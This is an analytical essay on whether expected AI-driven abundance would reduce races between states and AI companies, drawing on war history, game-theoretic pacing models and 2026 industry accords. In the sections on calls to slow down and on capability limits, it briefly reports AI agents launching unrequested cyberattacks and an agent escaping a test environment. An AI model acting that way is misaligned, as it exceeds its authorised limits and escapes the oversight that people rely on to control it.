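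Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 fits Copeland's argument, because the Americans had stopped selling Japan oil a few months earlier. In Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model, from *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, a weaker country that depends on imported strategic goods may attack first if it fears a blockade. They point out that Japan's attack doesn't fit the usual theory of preventive war, in which the leading power strikes a rival that is catching up.

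American controls on chip exports put China in a partly similar position. They also give China a reason to make its own chips, which would reduce the danger that Bonfatti and O'Rourke describe. But China might feel especially vulnerable until it can make them.

### Rivals that grow at different speeds

The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's growing power and the alarm it caused in Sparta. In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison identified 16 cases from the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. His critics object that he chose the cases himself and that some of the wars had other causes. All 12 wars began before any state had nuclear weapons, while two of the four peaceful cases came after 1945.

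The effect of shifts in power is hard to measure in larger studies because sharp shifts are rare. Gibler's *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* finds that differences in capability between neighbours change little over time. States tend to form in regional clusters and then develop in similar ways. Gibler concludes that the link between equal power and conflict mostly reflects the conditions in which neighbouring states were founded.

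If Gibler is right, the historical record provides less evidence about shifting power than many scholars have assumed. A sudden shift could still be dangerous, and AI might produce one within a few years, of a kind that neighbouring states have seldom experienced.

### The case of 1914

Europe in 1914 had more trade and higher incomes than ever before. German income per person had about doubled since 1870, by the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates. Britain and Germany still went to war that year, even though Britain was Germany's largest export market and Angell had already explained to a wide audience why conquest would not be profitable.

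Each of the theories discussed here can explain part of what happened:

- German generals expected Russia, with its fast-growing economy and new railways, to become too strong to defeat by about 1917, so they had a reason to fight sooner.
- Germany imported food and raw materials by sea, which the British navy could stop, and did stop once the war began.
- Decades of growth had paid for large armies and may have made leaders more confident of using them successfully.

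None of these was the immediate cause. The crisis began when a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and Austria-Hungary decided to crush Serbia to protect its own standing and survival. Neither Austria-Hungary nor Serbia was among the richest countries in Europe.

A defender of Drexler could reply that even the Germans were not rich by today's standards. On Maddison's figures, Germany's average income in 1913 was close to India's around 2010. The great powers of 1914 might therefore have belonged to the middle group that Boehmer and Sobek found most dangerous.

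A better defence is that leaders could expect only modest growth. The German economy grew by a little under 3 per cent a year, so expanding by half would have taken about fifteen years. In Drexler's model, growth of 50 per cent still leaves each side with good reason to try for most of the total. The war therefore does not test how leaders would act if they expected a thousandfold expansion. But it does show that leaders may accept enormous economic losses when they fear for their country's position, and German leaders would have had much more reason to fear if Russia had been about to grow a thousandfold.

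### Whether war has declined

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of nearly every kind, including war, has fallen over the long run. He gave commerce as one cause, along with stronger governments and changing moral attitudes. Great powers have not fought a general war since 1945, and rich countries have almost stopped fighting one another.

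The political scientist Bear Braumoeller replied in *Only the Dead* (2019) that the data showed no long-term decline in how often states started conflicts or in how deadly their wars were, though he found that conflicts between states became less frequent after the Cold War. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). He calculated that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

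Eighty years without a war on the scale of the two world wars is weak evidence that such wars have become rarer. If they started at random, on average once every fifty years, there would still be about a one in five chance of going that long without one.

The latest figures have made the optimistic view harder to defend. *UCDP* (2026), a summary of new data from Uppsala University's Conflict Data Program, reports eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since records began in 1946. Conflicts involving at least one state reached a record 65, and 13 of these killed at least 1,000 people in battle during the year. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 62 per cent of battle deaths worldwide.

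The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) uses the same data and lists fighting between India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia, as well as several conflicts involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States. Rustad (2026) notes in *Conflict trends* that several of these were old border disputes that had turned violent. Most of these countries are middle-income, as Boehmer and Sobek would expect, but the United States and Israel are rich.

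The Uppsala programme counts any conflict that kills at least 25 people in battle in a year, so a border clash can count as much as the invasion of Ukraine. The United Nations has also grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, which makes more than fourteen times as many pairs of states that could fight. Conflict per pair may still be less common than in the 1940s, although most of the added pairs are too far apart to have much to fight about.

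### Nuclear weapons, democracy and alliances

Even if wars between rich states have become rarer, wealth may not be the reason. France and Germany fought three times between 1870 and 1940. Since then both have become much richer, but they have also become stable democracies and joined an alliance led by the United States, and France has acquired nuclear weapons. Their case alone cannot show which change mattered most.

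The Cold War makes it easier to tell these causes apart. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little, led opposing alliances, and only the United States was both rich and democratic. They still avoided a direct war, most likely because of nuclear weapons, though luck may also have helped. But nuclear weapons cannot explain peace between countries that neither have them nor have an ally that does. Nuclear-armed countries can also still have smaller clashes, as India and Pakistan did in 2025.

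The effects of democracy are harder to separate from those of wealth. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Gartzke studied pairs of states from 1950 to 1992 and found fewer militarised disputes between those with developed economies, open markets and similar interests. Once he allowed for these factors, democracy no longer seemed to make a difference. Other studies he cites find that democracies keep peace with one another only if they are wealthy.

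*Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* checks Gartzke's result. To explain away the peace between democracies, an economic factor would have to be much more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs. Financial openness met this condition in only one decade, the 1980s, and with only one of two measures of democracy. So wealth and open markets probably do not account for the whole effect of democracy, though they may add to it.

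Alliances led by the United States cover most of the world's rich democracies. Members of these alliances have had less reason to fear one another because they share a protector that would oppose a war between them. Greece and Turkey still came close to war when Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, although both belonged to NATO.

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and trade heavily with each other, but they are not allies, and China is not a democracy. The peace among rich democracies is therefore weak evidence that greater wealth would keep the two countries from fighting.

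### What the record can say about a sudden expansion

The world economy grew about thirtyfold from 1870 to 1998, according to Maddison, and those years are nearly the whole period of Boehmer's study of growth. Thirtyfold growth is only about halfway to a thousandfold increase on a logarithmic scale, and it took more than a century. No researcher has data on states that expected to become hundreds of times richer within a decade or two.

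Projecting past trends that far can produce almost any answer, because effects that would look modest in historical data become very large. As an invented example, suppose each doubling of income reduced the risk of war by 10 per cent, and each extra percentage point of annual growth raised it by 5 per cent. A thousandfold increase in income would then reduce the risk by about 65 per cent, but raising annual growth from 3 per cent to 100 per cent would multiply it more than a hundred times.

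There are also few wars to learn from. According to a review published by ISSF, an online forum on security studies, one standard dataset lists just over 40 outbreaks of conflict between states from 1960 to 2001. To get enough cases, researchers often include any use of force between states, but findings from naval incidents and border skirmishes may not apply to a war between great powers.

Past growth was also slow enough for governments to adjust. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the events of the past century happen ten times as fast, but people think no faster than they do now. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the American government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

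## Whether the argument applies to competing AI companies

The two parties in Drexler's argument could be companies as well as states, and companies build most of the world's advanced AI. A company has less to fear from a rival than a state does, and it can ask a court to enforce an agreement with a partner. But its owners have less reason than a state does to be satisfied with a fair share.

### How companies differ from states

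Drexler's case assumes that extra wealth matters less to a party as it grows richer, which fits investors poorly. A pension fund with shares in hundreds of companies has barely more wealth when one of them doubles in value, so it values each extra dollar of that company's profit about equally. In the earlier example, where wealth would grow a thousandfold unless a failed grab wrecked that growth, such an owner would need only a 56 per cent chance of success to favour a grab, rather than 92 per cent.

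Spreading investments can also make owners indifferent to which company wins. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor with equal stakes in both would gain nothing if one took customers from the other, and would want to avoid a disaster that hurt everything else it owned.

Founders differ because they often have most of their wealth in one company. Extra money should lose value faster for them, unless they want it for causes that can absorb any amount. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Founders may also want influence over AI, or credit for building it first, which rivals cannot all have. But Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues for keeping OpenAI under nonprofit control, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

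A company can fail, but its rivals can't invade it. If it falls behind, its owners can sell it to a buyer who is legally required to pay, so the company has little reason to start anything like a preventive war. Coming second may still hurt a company more than a state, because a company has to keep raising money for chips and investors may prefer the leader. A company close to bankruptcy also has little to lose by cutting corners on safety.

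Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could add $0.2 trillion to its value by racing, with a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion and wipes out the company. Its owners' expected gain is $0.18 trillion and their expected loss is $0.1 trillion, so racing is profitable for them on average, although the world's expected loss is $10 trillion. This can be true even if investors know about the danger. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

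Companies can make binding deals more easily than states can. Two rivals could merge, swap shares or license each other's models, and a court could make either of them pay what it owed. This largely removes the commitment problem, as long as governments stay more powerful than the companies. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which governments might not, because AI companies could punish whole countries by cutting off their access to AI.

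### Antitrust law

The contracts that would most slow a race between AI companies may be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products can resemble a cartel agreement.

A concern for safety may not excuse an agreement between competitors to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had barred its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. Officials also have reason to be suspicious when an industry agrees to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled the case.

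Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool for stopping AI from concentrating economic power, and a broad exemption would weaken that tool.

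The Defense Production Act already provides a narrower route. It lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Officials could supervise an agreement on testing or training limits in the same way, and forbid the companies to discuss prices or customers.

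### A model of two companies

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Each company chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. A disaster can occur only while the more capable company's AI is ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) may rise as the gap widens.

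A company's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's improves. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more when both advance. If they race at full speed, their profits grow at α − β. If they pace themselves to match safety research, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate, at the price of the hazard. Joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing when

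effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate that would give racing the same value as the actual hazard does, which may grow during the race.

There is also a second threshold, (1 − g)α. Above it, a leading company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so a permanent race between the two is no longer stable. Between the thresholds, racing and pacing are both stable, as in an assurance game.

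In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, both companies prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but neither can bring about joint pacing alone. In this example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.0, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. For each unit of current profit, joint pacing is worth 0.400 and joint racing 0.345. If a company with a small lead slowed down until a racing rival caught up, and then raced again, it would get only 0.340.

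The next table converts the thresholds into yearly risks, with g still at one half and α still at twice β. The conversion assumes a constant hazard once AI is ahead of safety research.

| Yearly profit growth if both race | Yearly risk of disaster needed for stable pacing | Yearly risk above which a permanent race is unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 12.3% | 23.1% |
| 100% | 29.3% | 50% |

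Companies whose profits would grow by 30 per cent a year in a race have no selfish reason to pace themselves unless racing brings at least a one in eight chance of disaster each year, which is a very high risk.

The table also counts against the abundance argument. Multiplying all profits by a thousand would leave both thresholds unchanged, because racing and pacing would both become a thousand times more valuable. Faster profit growth raises the thresholds, because each year of delay then costs more. The model works only if companies discount future profits faster than those profits grow, so the last row applies only to extremely impatient owners. The direction of the effect is still clear.

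The result depends on companies valuing every dollar equally. If their owners had logarithmic utility and discounted the future by 10 per cent a year, they would do better if all the companies paced themselves than if all raced once the yearly risk reached about 4 per cent, however fast profits grew. Drexler's argument for restraint therefore applies at a much lower risk to a party that can be satisfied than to one that simply maximises profit.

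Faster safety research helps too. If it moved at three-quarters of racing speed instead of half, the 12.3 per cent in the table would fall to about 6 per cent. But if AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing, because safety research would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue in the meantime.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because a company that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. In the 30 per cent row, with owners discounting future profits by 40 per cent a year and a yearly risk of 13 per cent, pacing can be sustained only if companies can hide their progress for less than about four months. At a yearly risk of 15 per cent, that limit rises to about 15 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

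The model includes only two companies, but a real agreement would have to hold among at least four American ones while Chinese developers kept working. The model also leaves out the cost of development. Slowing down would save companies billions of dollars, which gives them another reason to do it, but also a motive to agree on a slowdown when there is no danger.

### What OpenAI promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made the best-known promise to give up a race. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's stated reason was the shared danger of a late race that left no time for precautions.

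OpenAI has not publicly invoked this promise in its charter, although Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. The charter lets OpenAI decide whether a rival's values are compatible with its own, and no rival could sue to enforce the promise.

OpenAI also tried to limit what its investors could gain. When it created a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled it. Like diminishing returns in Drexler's model, such a cap reduces what investors gain from a larger share. If a fair share of the market would return 200 times their money and a dominant share 360 times, they receive 100 times either way, so they have no reason to risk anything for dominance.

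OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would replace its cap on investors' returns with ordinary shares, and completed the change that October. Altman said the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not with many strong companies competing. Investors had also made some of their funding depend on a restructuring. Government pressure limited the change, and after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control, with about a quarter of the shares. So competition for capital led OpenAI to remove a cap that would have made investors easier to satisfy, at a time when they expected AI to become far more profitable.

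### The windfall clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed that AI companies sign a windfall clause, a binding contract to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1 per cent of the world's output (more than $1 trillion a year today). Signing early should be cheap, because each company thinks it is unlikely ever to earn that much.

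This proposal relies on shared gains more directly than any of the others, but the money would go to the public, not the losing companies. It would reduce rivalry mainly by making victory less profitable. If the clause took half of profits above the threshold, a winner above it would keep half of each extra dollar it earned by getting further ahead. A founder who wanted influence might still race just as hard, especially if he could choose where the donations went.

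No leading AI company is known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* promises to distribute AI's benefits "as widely as possible", but that phrase specifies no amount that a court could enforce. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) foresees flourishing "at a level that is currently difficult to imagine". OpenAI has raced even though its leaders evidently believe in abundance.

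### Calls to slow down

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to back international work on ways of pacing AI. It had 1,386 signatures by September, when Amodei published an essay with his own plan for slowing down. He gave two dangers as his reasons. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The essay treats abundance as a reason to keep building AI.

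Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that froze the companies' positions would benefit the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, the leader waits while its rival catches up. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so his plan is closer to freezing the companies' positions than to letting rivals catch up.

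Anthropic has taken some steps alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators and has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. To get rivals to compete on safety, he asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then tend to take more interest in that practice. If he is right, companies can gain staff and reputation by being careful, but not a share of AI's future wealth.

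### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". According to Basu, the one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord refers only vaguely to future laws.

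Light government pressure brought the companies into talks after a series of alarming safety failures. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the commitments as voluntary but adds that the White House was considering making them legally binding.

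The accord does not slow any company down. Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The accord could still help companies keep a later agreement on pace, because outside evaluators would make it harder for each company to race in secret.

### Limits on capability

The most specific proposal for limiting the pace came from OpenAI in November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. This closely resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, with perplexity representing capability and the ability to monitor AI representing safety. Companies could adopt the limits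 individually, which might reduce the antitrust problem.

A week later Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The lack of a formal penalty may be the least important of these omissions, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model the prospect of rivals racing again can be enough to deter cheating if the rivals notice it quickly.

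Shared danger again seems to be the main motive. OpenAI said that in September, after one of its agents escaped from a test environment, it had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". It wants common rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, which is how a company would reason in an assurance game.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with others on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. It measures what a model learns from training to predict text, but not what it later learns from reinforcement learning, such as how to write code or solve scientific problems. Companies could therefore stay within the limit while putting more effort into reinforcement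 learning.

Anthropic has proposed other measures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

Rivalry also limits what outside evaluators can reveal. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's reason, which was to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. If the same evaluators worked inside every leading company, they could tell each one whether the others were keeping to a limit without revealing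 their research.

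## Whether spreading the idea of abundance would ease the race

The leaders of the main AI companies already expect abundance, and they race anyway. Drexler hopes to reach officials, officers and advisers who don't expect it yet, because a government can't prefer a fair share of an expansion it hasn't considered. In *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’*, he argues that stability may depend on states competing less over resources, which roughly requires them to recognise how much AI could produce.

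Leaders would not have to be certain of abundance for the idea to ease the race. Suppose state A expects the total to grow by half, but sees some chance that AI will multiply it a thousandfold instead. As in earlier examples, A has logarithmic utility, and if it tries to take nine-tenths of the total and fails, it is left with what it owns today.

| Chance A gives to thousandfold growth | Chance of success A needs to justify a grab |
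|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 25% | 78% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 100% | 92% |

Persuading A that abundance has a one-in-ten chance of happening has nearly half the effect of convincing it completely. But, as in the earlier examples, the forecast makes no difference if a loser would still get a tenth of the new total.

### Waiting for a "hard shove"

Drexler set out his plan in the 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He began with the Overton window, the range of ideas a group will take seriously. In his view, the technologies policymakers find credible do not overlap at all with those that physics and engineering make realistic, so nobody can plan for the real future in an official meeting.

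The plan starts with versions of the technology that officials would find plausible. Drexler would talk about very cheap solar power on Earth rather than capturing energy on the scale of the solar system, and about stronger defences rather than perfect ones. He thinks these milder versions raise many of the same issues and call for the same policies.

Experts would then work out attractive policies in "track two" talks, which are unofficial meetings between people who have influence with their governments but do not speak for them. They would need to learn what each group fears, in that group's own terms. The talks would produce draft agreements and contingency plans. Drexler imagines officials replying that the experts are welcome to think about such things, and that the government may take their advice if any of it happens.

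Finally, the experts wait for the "hard shove" from reality that Drexler expects to discredit present policy and make leaders look for alternatives. By then, the prepared plan should be familiar in many institutions, with "everyone knowing that everyone else knows" that it would be a good direction. Rivals in an assurance game need this kind of shared knowledge.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. In its scenario, the US government turns to the plan in the late 2020s, after realising that it has no control over events while the race continues. The government acts because of the danger, not because it has calculated the value of half of a much larger economy.

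The milder forecasts in Drexler's plan are easier to believe but give officials less reason to share. If they picture an economy that doubles, trying to take everything needs only a 54 per cent chance of success to make sense, compared with 80 per cent if they picture a tenfold increase. The plan also involves a jolt to leaders' thinking, which could come at a bad moment. The event that convinces them of AI's importance may be a sudden leap by one country, which would show the others that they are losing.

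### Coercive cooperation

Drexler thinks coercive cooperation, in which one government presses its rival into a deal that benefits both, may be necessary because states can fail to act in their own interest. A state may not know that strong defences are possible, its armed forces may be organised around winning, or it may fear that the other side will cheat.

Much of the pressure on the rival would come from the race, which gets more frightening as AI develops faster, and ordinary diplomatic leverage would add to it. Drexler also expects some analysts and officials inside the rival's institutions to want the same outcome. He therefore advises against a public confrontation, which would make it harder for them to argue their case. The rival could apply the same pressure in return.

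Drexler thinks that warnings, in Schelling's sense, may be more believable than threats and less provocative. A state that says it will defend its homeland if attacked is giving a warning, and others believe it because the state would want to fight back anyway. If the state threatens a nuclear strike in response to an attack on its ally, an enemy may doubt it, because carrying out the threat could be suicidal. In an AI race, "accept inspections or we will sabotage your data centres" is a threat, while "if we both keep racing, neither of us can know how it will end" is a warning.

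A warning is harder to distinguish from a threat in a race than when a state is defending its homeland. A is warning of a danger that its own AI programme helps to create, and B can reply that A could reduce the danger by stopping. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler adds that building up forces gives a state leverage for this kind of diplomacy. B would see A's forces grow while A told it that the buildup was for B's own good. Unless A offered at the same time to limit its own programme, B would have little reason to take A's message as a warning rather than a threat.

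### How the message could backfire

News of an enormous prize may attract more competitors. In the earlier model where the winner takes all the growth, even risk-averse rivals spend far more on the contest when they expect a thousandfold expansion. Rendall and colleagues expect some developers to gamble on superintelligence without making it safe, because the potential benefits are so large.

A forecast can also set off a final scramble for position, because leaders who expect abundance in ten years know how long they have to get ahead. The forecast's effect therefore depends heavily on whether leaders also hear about a way to share that abundance.

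Rivals may also see talk of abundance as a cover for dominance, and some American proposals give them reason to. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described an "entente strategy" in which allied democracies would move ahead quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then have AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, or face a superior army if they refused. For the Chinese Communist Party, accepting would mean giving up power.

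Drexler is aware that his message may be distorted as it spreads. He writes in the *Framework* that complex ideas which spread casually "almost always round to false". The short version of his message would be that AI will make someone fabulously rich, which is a reason to race. People repeating it are most likely to leave out that fighting could destroy the growth and that a fair share is nearly as good as victory.

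### What talk of a race has done

Researchers have worried about race rhetoric for almost as long as governments have used it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race, such as weaker safety work and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other descriptions that might encourage cooperation. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge essay collection, takes up the same theme. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the race story is powerful because it can fulfil itself, whether or not it is accurate.

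In a 2026 paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors traced who had spread the story in Washington that the US was in an AI race with China. One of the four summarises the findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California AI safety bill, with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told voters the bill would let China take the lead. Meanwhile, China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

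The most awkward finding for Drexler is that when a network of the kind he wants brought ideas about transformative AI into the US government, the government concluded that it had to win the race. Under President Biden, this small network of researchers, officials and foundations spread the ideas that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. These ideas helped to produce a strategy of holding China back by restricting its access to chips. One member of the network, Jason Matheny, had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which later published Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*.

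Several officials under President Trump doubt that AGI is near, and they have been more willing to sell chips to China. This fits the pattern, although lobbying by chip companies is another explanation. Neither administration based its policy on the idea that half of a vast total might be enough, so the episode is evidence about the effects of believing in powerful AI but not about the effects of believing in Paretotopia. It does suggest that belief in powerful AI spreads more easily than belief in Paretotopia.

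American rhetoric has also weakened people in China who argue for AI safety rules, the kind of allies that coercive cooperation relies on. The first line of the American AI plan of July 2025 declared a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that month said this made things very hard for those arguing for safety rules in China.

China has its own rhetoric about an AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Wen Gao, who called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in the Communist Party's newspaper. A change of tone in Washington would not end that rivalry, but it would give Chinese hawks fewer American statements to quote.

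### Experiments with messages

Few studies have tested how people react to different accounts of AI, and none included an account of a thousandfold expansion. GovAI's 2018 survey, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, comes closest. Some Americans read a short news article before giving their views on military AI and on cooperation with China. One article urged the United States to stay ahead. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk on the danger and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

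Only the article with Musk's warning made much difference. It led to a 27 per cent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The appeal to common humanity, which is closer to Drexler's message, had little effect. None of the articles raised support for cooperation much. Most people already mildly favoured both cooperation and more military spending.

Good news about AI can make people less cautious about it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment. The positive accounts lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidising it. If promises of wealth work the same way, they would increase demand for AI without increasing demand for restraint.

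RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a similar pattern. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership in the field was more important, but they were no more worried about China leading. RAND takes this to mean that many of them want to seize the technology's opportunities. The survey can't show whether learning about AI changed anyone's mind, but it gives no sign that people who see AI's promise are less concerned about who is ahead.

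### When expert networks changed policy

The best precedent for Drexler's plan is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. At a meeting in India in 1964, American scientists argued that missile defences would only lead each side to build more missiles. Their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced at first. As late as 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson and his defence secretary that defence was moral and attack immoral. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which tightly limited such defences.

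The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives the scientists' contacts much of the credit for changing Soviet minds. Moscow also had practical reasons to bargain, because missile defences were expensive and worked badly, and the United States had started building its own. Drexler hopes ideas and pressure will work together in much the same way.

But the scientists taught two governments that large defences are dangerous, while Drexler wants governments to build defences on an enormous scale. Strategists trained on the ABM Treaty will ask what happens if one side finishes its shield first. Persuasion can also wear off, as it did when the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

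Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers match the last step of the plan even more closely. In the early 1980s Georgy Arbatov, who ran a Soviet institute that studied the United States, sat on an international commission that developed the idea of "common security", under which rivals can be safe only together. Soviet leaders had little use for the idea until Gorbachev took power in 1985 and sought a way out of the arms race. In 1986 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov helped American scientists set up earthquake sensors near a Soviet nuclear test site, which showed that outsiders could check a test ban. In 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops.

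Other scholars think the failing Soviet economy would have forced him to retreat anyway. Economic trouble probably explains why he wanted a change, and the advisers' work helps explain which change he chose. This is a problem for Drexler because the economic pressure came from scarcity. A leader who expects vast new wealth doesn't have the same reason to stop an arms race as one who can no longer afford it.

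In 1946 a group of experts including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority should control dangerous nuclear materials and develop atomic energy for everyone's benefit. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version at the United Nations, with punishments that no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to support the plan. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

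Stalin might have refused any version of the plan, but this one had weaknesses that an AI proposal could share. Americans wrote it without Soviet colleagues, and under its terms, the side that was behind would have had to stop first and trust the leader to share later. Rendall and colleagues note that some current proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research face the same obstacles.

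### Diplomacy in 2026

So far, diplomats have talked about sharing AI's benefits but have used its dangers to argue for rules. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. Poorer countries were asking for the means to produce wealth as well as a promise of future wealth. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants asked for regional pools of AI chips. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build and test AI on its own terms.

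The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Shared verification methods would help with almost any later agreement, including one on how to divide the gains from AI.

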